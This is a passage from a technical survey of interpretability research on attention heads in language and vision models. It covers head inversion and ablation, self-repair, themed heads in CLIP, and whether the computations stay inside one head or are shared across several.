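With random heads, the median frequency stayed between 0.88 and 1.32 in every condition. Suppressing colours changed a dachshund's "a pink sweater" to "a sweater", and suppressing quantities changed two men holding a cheque to one man. Promoting quantities changed two women walking dogs to three people walking two dogs, so the heads can add number words regardless of what is in the picture.

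These are the strongest results in the study because the effect works in both directions. Almost any damage to a model might make it mention fewer colours, but is unlikely to make it mention more. The concepts are narrow, though. Colour words occur in texts about food, sport and fashion, so a colour head is not a domain head in the way a head for law would be.

The method was less reliable in other models. In Gemma3-12B, inverting 32 colour heads left colour words about as common as before (1.06), while inverting 32 random heads cut them to 0.27. Inverting the random heads also reduced caption quality to 0.25, so colour words became rarer because the captions had largely broken down, not because of a specific effect on colour.

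A keyword list can select the wrong heads. Gemma3's tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces, some of them single letters, and a list that included such words would have selected heads that write individual letters and have nothing to do with sentiment. Basile and colleagues therefore kept only sentiment words that are a single token. They acknowledge that an incomplete or noisy list can bias the selection in other cases too.

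### Inverting a head and removing it

Inverting a head is a harsher test than removing it. If a head adds 2 to the score of "France", removing it lowers the score by 2, but inverting it lowers the score by 4, and later layers also receive the reversed signal. In LLaVA-NeXT-13B, inverting 32 heads reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to zero. A model that had only lost information about digits should still have guessed right about 10% of the time, so the inversion either pushed the model away from the right digit or stopped it from giving valid answers.

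Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a scale on which to compare such changes. They take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it, and record the activation of one unit on each. If $m$ is the midpoint between the two activations and $\Delta$ is the false one minus the true one, then setting the unit to a value $v$ on the true statement is a dose of

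$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

The unaltered model is at +1. At 0, the unit no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it behaves as if the true statement were false.

Suppose a unit's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Then $m=2$ and $\Delta=-2$. Setting the unit to zero is a dose of −2, which goes beyond the value for the false statement. Flipping its sign, from 3 to −3, is a dose of −5. Both changes also remove what the unit contributes to both true and false statements. If a country head writes something on every question, inverting the head also reverses that contribution, which may be one reason answers about other subjects got worse in Mistral.

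On a true-or-false task in four models, Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses of later units were roughly linear for doses between −1 and +1 but levelled off below −1. The effect of a large dose is therefore a poor guide to what a head contributes in normal use. A milder version of the country experiment would replace each head's output on a country question with its output on a similar question about something else.

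### How the rest of the model compensates

Removing a head can also understate how much it normally contributes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer often made up for part of the loss. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. A model might therefore still write good legal prose without its law head, even if that head normally contributes a good deal.

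Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head adds directly to the score of the correct next token with how much the score falls when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If the head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the score rose when the head's output was replaced.

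Some of this repair happens without any other head or MLP changing. Before the final scores are calculated, layer normalisation divides the residual vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the vector counts for more. If nothing else changes, the score changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

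where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Take a score of 10, of which the head supplied 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Components that normally counteract a head can also produce repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If removing the head also removes the subtraction, the score falls by only 0.3. Attention heads can do this too. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that two heads that lower the scores of names account for 39% of the self-repair after GPT-2 small's name movers are removed.

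The name movers also show that repair can hide most of a loss. GPT-2 small normally prefers the right name in sentences about John and Mary by a margin of 2.57. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main name movers changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the heads' separate effects.

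Their method for finding backups is to measure how much the effect of removing a head $u$ grows once a set of heads $P$ has gone:

$$\text{growth}_u=\mathcal E(\text{remove }u\text{ after }P)-\mathcal E(\text{remove }u\text{ alone}),$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the size of the change in the model's predictions. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looks only at the intact model. The backups no longer stood out when Gong and colleagues began by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so this repair is specific to the heads removed. The same procedure could be used on a suspected law head, by removing it and then checking which other heads have become more important for court reports but not for recipes.

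It is less clear whether backups switch on when needed. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the compensating units always oppose the original signal, in proportion to its strength, and that removing the signal only ends this opposition. Their evidence is that the response followed a straight line for 68 of the 81 directions they tested in the four larger models. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect also responded in a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal. This is good evidence that these units do not switch on suddenly, but three of the GPT-2 heads did not fit the pattern, and the tests covered only one task, true-or-false judgements.

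The distinction affects how to interpret the experiments with inverted heads. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of "France" and a later unit always subtracts half of whatever the head adds, for a total of 0.5. Removing the head lowers the total to 0, and inverting it lowers the total to −0.5. Inversion changes the total twice as much as removal does, but the later unit halves the effect in both cases. If a dormant backup took over instead, removing the head might have almost no effect, while inverting it could still do serious damage because the backup would have to cancel the inverted signal as well as replace the original one.

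### Removing a few heads, or only one

Removing heads can still produce large effects on its own. Elhelo and Geva showed this for dozens of heads at a time in their experiments with relations between words. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Setting the output of only five heads to zero reduced performance on the target ability by up to 60% and left unrelated abilities largely intact.

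They found these heads by removing many different subsets, recording the model's accuracy each time, and estimating how much each head had contributed to the losses. If $y$ lists the accuracies, $\beta_0$ is the baseline and $\Phi$ records which heads were missing in each of $M$ trials, the estimate is

$$\hat x=\arg\min_x\;\frac{1}{2M}\lVert y-(\beta_0+\Phi x)\rVert_2^2+\mu\lVert x\rVert_1 .$$

The last term pushes most heads' values to zero, on the assumption that only a few matter. The method treats interactions between heads as noise, although self-repair is one of these interactions. But because it removes heads in groups, it sometimes removes a head together with its backup, and can then detect a loss that removing either one alone would not reveal.

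This is better evidence than inversion that some heads are necessary for an ability, and the mathematics heads mattered on two sets of problems. Bair and colleagues also found "universal" heads whose removal harms many abilities at once, so a head that matters for code may not be specific to code. The task-specific heads were not sufficient on their own, since performance was poor when the team kept them and removed most of the others.

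In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) asked two versions of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. One version had been fine-tuned on medical text. They scored each head by how often its direct contribution alone favoured the right answer. Head 24 in layer 17, head 3 in layer 26 and head 1 in layer 31 stood out in both versions.

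It is too early to call these medical heads. They had to favour the letter of the right option, so they may help with multiple-choice questions in general, like the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a second task, which involved judging whether a term was jargon, the medically trained version applied the label too readily. Keng and Sun brought it up to the level of the general version by reweighting each component's contribution. Some of the components that mattered also helped to recognise jargon in materials science, so they seem to respond at least partly to technical language in general.

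These experiments don't establish what a single domain head does, because they either change several components together or measure a head without removing it. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes a way to change just one head, by scaling its output, or a single dimension within it, at every position in the text. This also blocks information that the head wrote at an earlier word for later layers to use, which a change at the last position alone would miss. For subject areas, the closest result is still the older one from Pythia-1.4B, where turning down a single head with geographical word lists made the model recall fewer capitals. Millidge and Black deleted even less, one direction at a time, and this rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

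### Themed heads in a vision model

The clearest themed heads may be in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space so that a picture lies close to its description. Researchers can label a head's output more easily in this space because they can compare it with whole phrases instead of single tokens. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, found that nearly all of the direct contribution to the final image vector in a 24-layer version of CLIP came from the last four attention layers.

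They then labelled the 64 heads in those layers with an algorithm called TEXTSPAN. From a pool of 3,498 descriptions, it picks the one along which a head's output varies most between images, removes that direction from the data and repeats. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes its relation to the matching pursuit in *Head Pursuit*. Many heads had an obvious theme:

| Head | Theme | Examples of descriptions |
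|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | Places in the world | The Arizona desert, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | A semicircular arch, an oval, a sphere |
| Layer 22, head 6 | Animals | Soaring birds, dogs, a dragonfly |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | Charcoal grey, sepia, red |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | Six subjects, four people, the number 3 |

This is much like Millidge and Black's view that each head has one broad subject and each direction covers part of it. But Gandelsman and colleagues had ChatGPT write extra descriptions for patterns they had already noticed, such as colours, so the pool of descriptions made some themes easier to find than others. They also report that not every head has a clear role. Those without one may have no coherent theme, have a theme that the pool did not cover, or make sense only in combination with other heads. *Quantifying and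 Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) compared six CLIP-like models and found that larger ones were generally easier to interpret.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the location heads on pictures of birds against misleading backgrounds, such as waterbirds on land. CLIP tends to classify the bird by its background, so removing location information should help. They replaced the direct contribution of every location head with its average and measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. For comparison, they altered ten random heads and kept the best result from five attempts.

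| Version of CLIP | Location heads altered | Random heads altered | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 | 72.9% | 57.7% | 47.7% |
| ViT-B-16 | 57.5% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| ViT-H-14 | 43.3% | 37.0% | 37.2% |

The design avoids two weaknesses of the language experiments. Each head keeps its average output, so the change is milder than inversion. Only the heads' direct contributions to the final vector change, so later heads receive their usual input and cannot compensate. An improvement in accuracy is also harder to attribute to general damage. But the test still changes several heads together, and it cannot show what a location head contributes through later layers.

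In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) applied the SVD to the OV matrix of each of the same 64 heads, as Millidge and Black had done for GPT-2, and described each singular direction with a few concepts from a list of 1.35 million. The strongest direction of head 8 in layer 23 covers shades of red, and that of head 7 in layer 22 covers winter scenes. The fourth direction of head 11 in layer 21, which TEXTSPAN had linked to places, covers beaches, surfing and southern California. TEXTSPAN uses a head's output on images, while the SVD uses only its weights, so their agreement on this head is good evidence that it deals with places.

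The coherence of the descriptions is weaker evidence, because it comes partly from the algorithm, which adds a bonus for concepts that resemble the ones it has already chosen.

The researchers also ran the test on birds. According to the supplement to *From Weights to Concepts*, a language model rated how strongly each of the 4,096 directions related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set the strength of the related ones to zero. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. It fell to 45.1% when they zeroed the same number of random directions instead, and rose to 68.0% when they zeroed whole location heads.

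Gentile and colleagues present this as an advantage of editing parts of a head. But the gain over removing whole heads is only 2.6 points, less than the difference between setting the heads to zero (68.0%) and replacing them with their averages, as Gandelsman and colleagues had done (72.9%). If the location heads also did much else that helps to recognise birds, preserving it should have made a larger difference. On this task, at least, treating each location head as having a single theme makes the result only slightly worse.

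## Whether the work stays inside one head

Most of the evidence so far comes from studying heads one at a time. But all the heads in a layer add their outputs to the same residual stream, and later layers receive only the total. If several heads each handle part of the model's processing of legal text, a description of any one could be badly incomplete.

### One attention pattern per head

The case for treating the head as a unit is that everything it writes depends on a single attention pattern. Let $A^h$ be the table of attention weights of head $h$, and $X$ the table of residual vectors, with one row for each position. The layer then writes

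$$Y=\sum_h A^h X\,W_{OV}^h .$$

Suppose we remove a rule $D$ from the OV matrix of head 1 and add it to that of head 2. The output changes by

$$(A^2-A^1)\,X\,D .$$

If "judge" contains 2 units of law and the rule doubles the law component, the rule writes 3.6 units in head 1, which puts 90% of its attention on "judge", and 0.4 units in head 2, which puts 10% there. Directions inside one head share an attention pattern, so they can be rotated into one another, but mixing directions from different heads generally changes what the model computes.

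The exception is when two heads attend to the same words. Then $A^1=A^2$, the change is zero, and only the sum of the two OV matrices matters. How much the boundary between two heads matters therefore depends on how differently they attend, which can vary between texts.

This argument shows that heads perform separate calculations, but not that each one makes sense on its own, because the model could use them in combination.

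### Two heads that share one behaviour

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* introduced attention head superposition through a toy model by Jermyn, Olah and Henighan. They trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. In a skip-trigram, an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one. The phrases Elhage and colleagues discussed, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", are skip-trigrams that conflict when one head handles both.

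When the data contained more of these conflicting patterns than the model had heads, each pattern ended up in at least two heads. The researchers took this as a sign of superposition and warned that studying a single head in isolation could be misleading.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how two heads can solve the task. Applied to the phrases with "keep", the first head always attends to the current word and promotes its completion, as if "keep" had already occurred. The second head attends to "keep" if it is there, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current word and cancels the first head's output. If each effect has a strength of 3, the scores are:

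| Text | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | "mind" +3 | 0 | "mind" +3 |
| "keep … at" | "bay" +3 | 0 | "bay" +3 |
| "in", without "keep" | "mind" +3 | "mind" −3 | 0 |
| "at", without "keep" | "bay" +3 | "bay" −3 | 0 |

Together the heads never produce "keep … in bay". Studied alone, the first head would seem to complete "in" with "mind" in any context, and the second would seem to suppress "mind". Ablation could mislead as well. Removing the second head has no effect on sentences with "keep", but makes "mind" more likely after "in" in all other sentences. A law head could be half of such a pair, promoting legal words in every text while another head cancels that effect unless the text is legal.

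In practice, the trained heads divided the skip-trigrams between them rather than separating this cleanly. Two heads could handle many patterns without errors, so there was no shortage of space. Anthropic was therefore no longer certain that "superposition" was the right description, though one behaviour still depends on two heads.

A follow-up, *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, uses a task in which the answer depends on which two of four signal tokens a sequence contains. One head attends to token 2 if it is present, and otherwise to 3, 4 or 1, in that order. The other head's order is 1, 4, 3, 2. If the sequence contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3, which rules out a 2, so it promotes the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to 4, which rules out a 1, so it promotes the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and 4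 is the only one that both heads promote. A single head with at least four dimensions can solve the same task, so the sharing is again not due to a shortage of space.

This kind of sharing can be undone, at least in toy models. *Gated Attention Blocks* trained a modified attention layer to imitate the original, and moved each skip-trigram that several heads had shared onto a single head.

### Five features in two heads

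A second toy model comes closer to superposition in the strict sense. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) started with five attention features, each with its own attention pattern $A_f$ and OV matrix $W_f$. The trained model had only two heads, each a weighted mixture of the five. If the two numbers in $m_f$ are the weights of feature $f$ in the two heads, the model's output before a final ReLU is

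$$\sum_f\sum_g (m_f\cdot m_g)\;A_f\,X\,W_g .$$

The terms with $f=g$ are intended, and the others are interference because they apply one feature's attention pattern to another feature's OV matrix. An attention pattern for legal words would then also move information about food. Five directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other. If they are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a dot product of 0.31 and the other pairs −0.81. Training produced a geometry much like that in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but the researchers usually saw it only when most entries of the OV matrices were zero.

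This set-up makes sharing almost unavoidable because it has only two heads for five features. It also lets a head take any weighted mixture of attention patterns, whereas a real head has to produce its pattern with one softmax. The model therefore shows that heads could be packed in this way, but not that language models do it. In 2026, Luger and colleagues had no confirmed example from a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. The line-breaking heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 don't qualify, because each can be interpreted on its own.

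Bushnaq and colleagues suggest reserving the term "superposition" for layers that perform more computations than the number of heads they use for them. By that standard, most of the evidence from real models concerns work shared between heads and does not establish superposition.

### Features with their own mixture of heads

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for shared features in an 18-layer language model. They first tried a wide replacement layer with many simple heads, which produced some recognisable heads but was hard to train. They then developed multitoken transcoders, which keep the original layer's attention patterns and let each feature combine them in its own way.

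An encoder, much like that of an SAE, first measures how active each feature is at every position. Each feature has its own list of weights, one for each head, which combine the heads' attention patterns into a single pattern. This pattern carries the feature's activity to later positions, where a decoder turns it into a vector. In symbols,

$$y_i\approx\sum_k\sum_{j\le i}\Big(\sum_h \ell_{kh}\,a^h_{ij}\Big)\,f_k(x_j)\,d_k ,$$

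where $f_k(x_j)$ is the activity of feature $k$ at position $j$, $\ell_{kh}$ is its weight for head $h$, and $d_k$ is the direction it writes.

Suppose a legal feature has weights of 0.7 and 0.5 for two heads, and those heads put 80% and 40% of their attention on "judge". The feature's combined attention to "judge" is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.76. If the feature has a strength of 3 at "judge", its strength at the later position is 3 × 0.76, or about 2.3.

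The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers, then trained versions in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, the restricted versions usually needed two to four times as many active features. Their features also connected seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

This is good evidence for sharing in a real model, but less constrained features would probably fit better even if the model kept each of its own features in one head. For instance, many of the learned features give positive weight to the current token and negative weight to the previous one, which no single head can do because attention weights are never negative. Jermyn and colleagues describe the result as only a moderate update towards attention superposition.

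Features with similar head weights form groups that are somewhat like heads, because their members attend in the same way but differ in what they move. The groups the team describes handle induction, position within a sentence or clause, delimiters such as brackets, and induction in code. The code induction group is the closest to a domain, although repetition defines it as much as code does. The team reports no group for law, food or another broad subject. Group sizes varied smoothly from small to large, so broad units did not form a separate class.

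Heads in different layers may also share features. For the same error, an SAE trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. Some reduction would be likely even if the two layers did unrelated work, because both read from the same residual stream, so one feature for "legal text" could describe the input of both.

The main limitation of multitoken transcoders is that they take the attention patterns from the original model, so they cannot explain why a head attends to legal words. When the team tried to split these patterns into matching pairs of query and key features, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the patterns.

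### Thousands of heads with one direction each

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns new attention patterns as well. He and colleagues train a replacement for each attention layer that receives the same input and has to reproduce the same output. The replacement has thousands of small heads, or units, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

$$z_i^h=\sum_{j\le i}a^h_{ij}\,(x_j\cdot w_v^h),\qquad y_i\approx\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top }K} z_i^h\,w_o^h .$$

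The first formula gives the strength of unit $h$ at position $i$. Only the $K$ strongest units at each position contribute to the output.

| Model | Layers replaced | Original heads per layer | Units per layer | Separate QK circuits per layer | Units active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | all 12 | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | all 32 | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 |

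The units are simpler than ordinary heads in what they write but not in how they attend. Performance fell sharply when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, or when a layer had fewer separate QK circuits than original heads. To save parameters, 64 units in Pythia, or 128 in Llama, share one QK circuit. Such a group is almost the same as an ordinary head, except that only a few of its output directions are active at a time. Even so, each replacement layer has eight times as many parameters as the original.

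The team estimated how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributes to each unit, then counted the heads needed to account for more than 90% of that unit.

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | About a half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

He and colleagues report in their main text that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, but that figure matches only the units that need three or more. Including units that need two, the share is about half. However, the 90% threshold is strict. A unit that gets 85% of its output from one head and 10% from another counts as shared, although most people would assign it to the first head. One clearly shared unit predicts "you" in repeated phrases and comes almost equally from heads 0 and 7 of layer 5. Both are induction heads, so the unit combines similar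 work from two heads and doesn't reveal a function that neither has alone.

The degree of sharing between heads showed no clear trend across layers, so late heads are about as self-contained as early ones, at least in this small model.

Some units respond to particular subjects. In Pythia-160M, one in layer 8 responds to Apple and its products, and one in layer 10 to years of birth and death. Llama-3.1-8B has units with broader themes, such as the presidency. He et al. hypothesise that these themed units keep a topic available and favour vocabulary that suits it. They traced units to original heads only in Pythia, so nobody knows whether a themed unit in Llama comes mostly from one head or from several.

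Broad domains are hard to find with Lorsa because each unit has only one output direction. If a real head handled all of law with one attention pattern and many output directions, Lorsa would split it into many narrow units. Luger and colleagues make the same objection about copying, which can also involve many directions. Shared QK circuits partly solve this problem. Units that share a circuit often do related but distinct things, so a law head might reappear as a group of units for lawsuits, prisons and insurance. In other cases, the units that share a circuit have no clear connection, which looks more like a head with several unrelated functions.

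Lorsa also leaves some of the original layer's output unexplained. In one comparison of ways to set the QK weights, the best version missed 11.2% of the variation in that output, and the version that kept the original heads' QK weights fixed missed 12.4%. He et al. conclude that training learns something the original QK weights lack, but the small difference suggests that the original attention patterns are nearly good enough. It may be mainly the OV circuits that need dividing or combining.

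### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Bushnaq and colleagues divide the model's own weights instead of training a replacement layer. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A small network then estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1.

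Training tries to make as few pieces as possible important while preserving the model's predictions. To check the estimates, it multiplies every piece by a number $m_c$:

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,U_c V_c^{\top},\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1 ,$$

where $V_c$ is the direction a piece reads, $U_c$ the direction it writes and $g_c$ its estimated importance. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay unchanged, whereas training may scale one with an importance of 0 to anything between nothing and its full strength. Training chooses some of these numbers at random and others to do as much damage as possible. This should expose pieces that seem unnecessary only because another piece happens to cancel them.

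Nothing in the method confines a piece to one head, because a layer's query matrix contains the query weights of all its heads. Each piece of the query or key matrix has a slice $U^h$ for every head $h$. Without scaling and positional information, the attention score in that head becomes a sum over pairs of query and key pieces:

$$\text{score}^h_{ij}=\sum_{c,c'}(x_i\cdot V_{Q,c})\,\big(U^h_{Q,c}\cdot U^h_{K,c'}\big)\,(V_{K,c'}\cdot x_j).$$

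The same pair can therefore raise attention to the same word in several heads, by different amounts.

The team decomposed all four layers of a 67-million-parameter language model with six heads per layer. They studied attention mainly in layer 1, the second of the four. No query or key piece there belonged to only one head. On its own, this is weak evidence that the work is spread across heads, because the method doesn't discourage small, unimportant weights in other heads.

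An ablation provides better evidence. Head 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads also attend to recent tokens. One query piece, active at almost every token, seemed to cause this. Removing it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect.

The heads that share this rule still seem to move different information. Their OV circuits overlap little more than random matrices would, and mostly read from different parts of the residual stream. Several heads could attend to a word by the same rule while one moves its legal content and another its grammatical role. So even if heads share part of a QK circuit, a domain could still be specific to one of them.

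Another behaviour, attending from verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there", is shared by fewer heads. It lies mainly in head 3, with a smaller part in head 5 and almost nothing in the others. Some computations therefore stay mostly within one head even when the method ignores head boundaries.

Most of the attention pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues describe respond to grammar, punctuation or position. Two come closer to responding to a subject. One responds to words about time and, to a lesser extent, place, and the other responds to titles and introductions, particularly those of scientific papers. Neither covers a domain like law or food, and the pieces are in layer 1, which is too early to test claims about late heads. The last layer would be a better place to look because it has about four times as many active pieces, counting both attention and MLPs.

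The decomposition is also imperfect. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and the decomposed version has a loss of 2.72 with all the pieces active. Random removals raise this to 2.84, about the loss the original model had reached after 27% of its training. A long enough search for damaging combinations still makes the predictions collapse. Some pieces seemed to have two unrelated roles, depending on whether the input pointed along or against the piece's reading direction. Dropping the head boundary therefore doesn't guarantee units with a single role.

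The number of active pieces stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as the team increased the number available. This method would therefore be less likely than SAEs and similar methods to split a broad legal piece, if one existed, into narrower ones just because more pieces were available.

### What regrouping could do to a domain

A clean domain may appear only when the outputs of several heads are added together. Suppose two heads attend to the same word in a court report. One writes 3 units of law and 2 of food, and the other writes 3 units of law and −2 of food. Together they write 6 units of law and no food. An analyst who studied each head separately would see two mixtures of law and food. Removing the second head would raise the scores of food words, so the analyst might mistake it for a head that suppresses food.

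Regrouping could also break up an apparent domain. A law head might have one direction for lawsuits and another for prisons, each working with matching directions in other heads. The more natural units would then be a lawsuit feature and a prison feature that span several heads, and the law head would just happen to contain parts of both. In *Head Pursuit*, inverting more heads had larger effects. This fits the idea that heads share topics, but it would also happen if each head dealt with its own part of a subject.

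To test a head suspected of specialising in law, one could first compare its attention pattern on court reports with those of the other heads in its layer. If another head has almost the same pattern, the boundary between the two is arbitrary on those texts, and their OV matrices should be analysed together. A distinctive pattern would support treating the head as the unit of analysis, especially if moving its legal rules to other heads made predictions on court reports much worse.

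A multitoken transcoder on the same layer could show which heads legal features get their attention patterns from. If most of those features relied almost entirely on the one head, and restricting each feature to a single head made the transcoder only slightly worse on legal text, that would be evidence that the work stays inside that head. It would be evidence against this if the features regularly combined several heads and became harder to interpret under the restriction.

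Checking whether one head cancels another's effect requires a different test. One could remove the suspected law head and each other head in the layer, first separately and then in pairs, on both court reports and recipes. If removing a second head made legal words more likely in recipes, and removing the law head as well reversed the change, the pair would be a better unit than either head alone.
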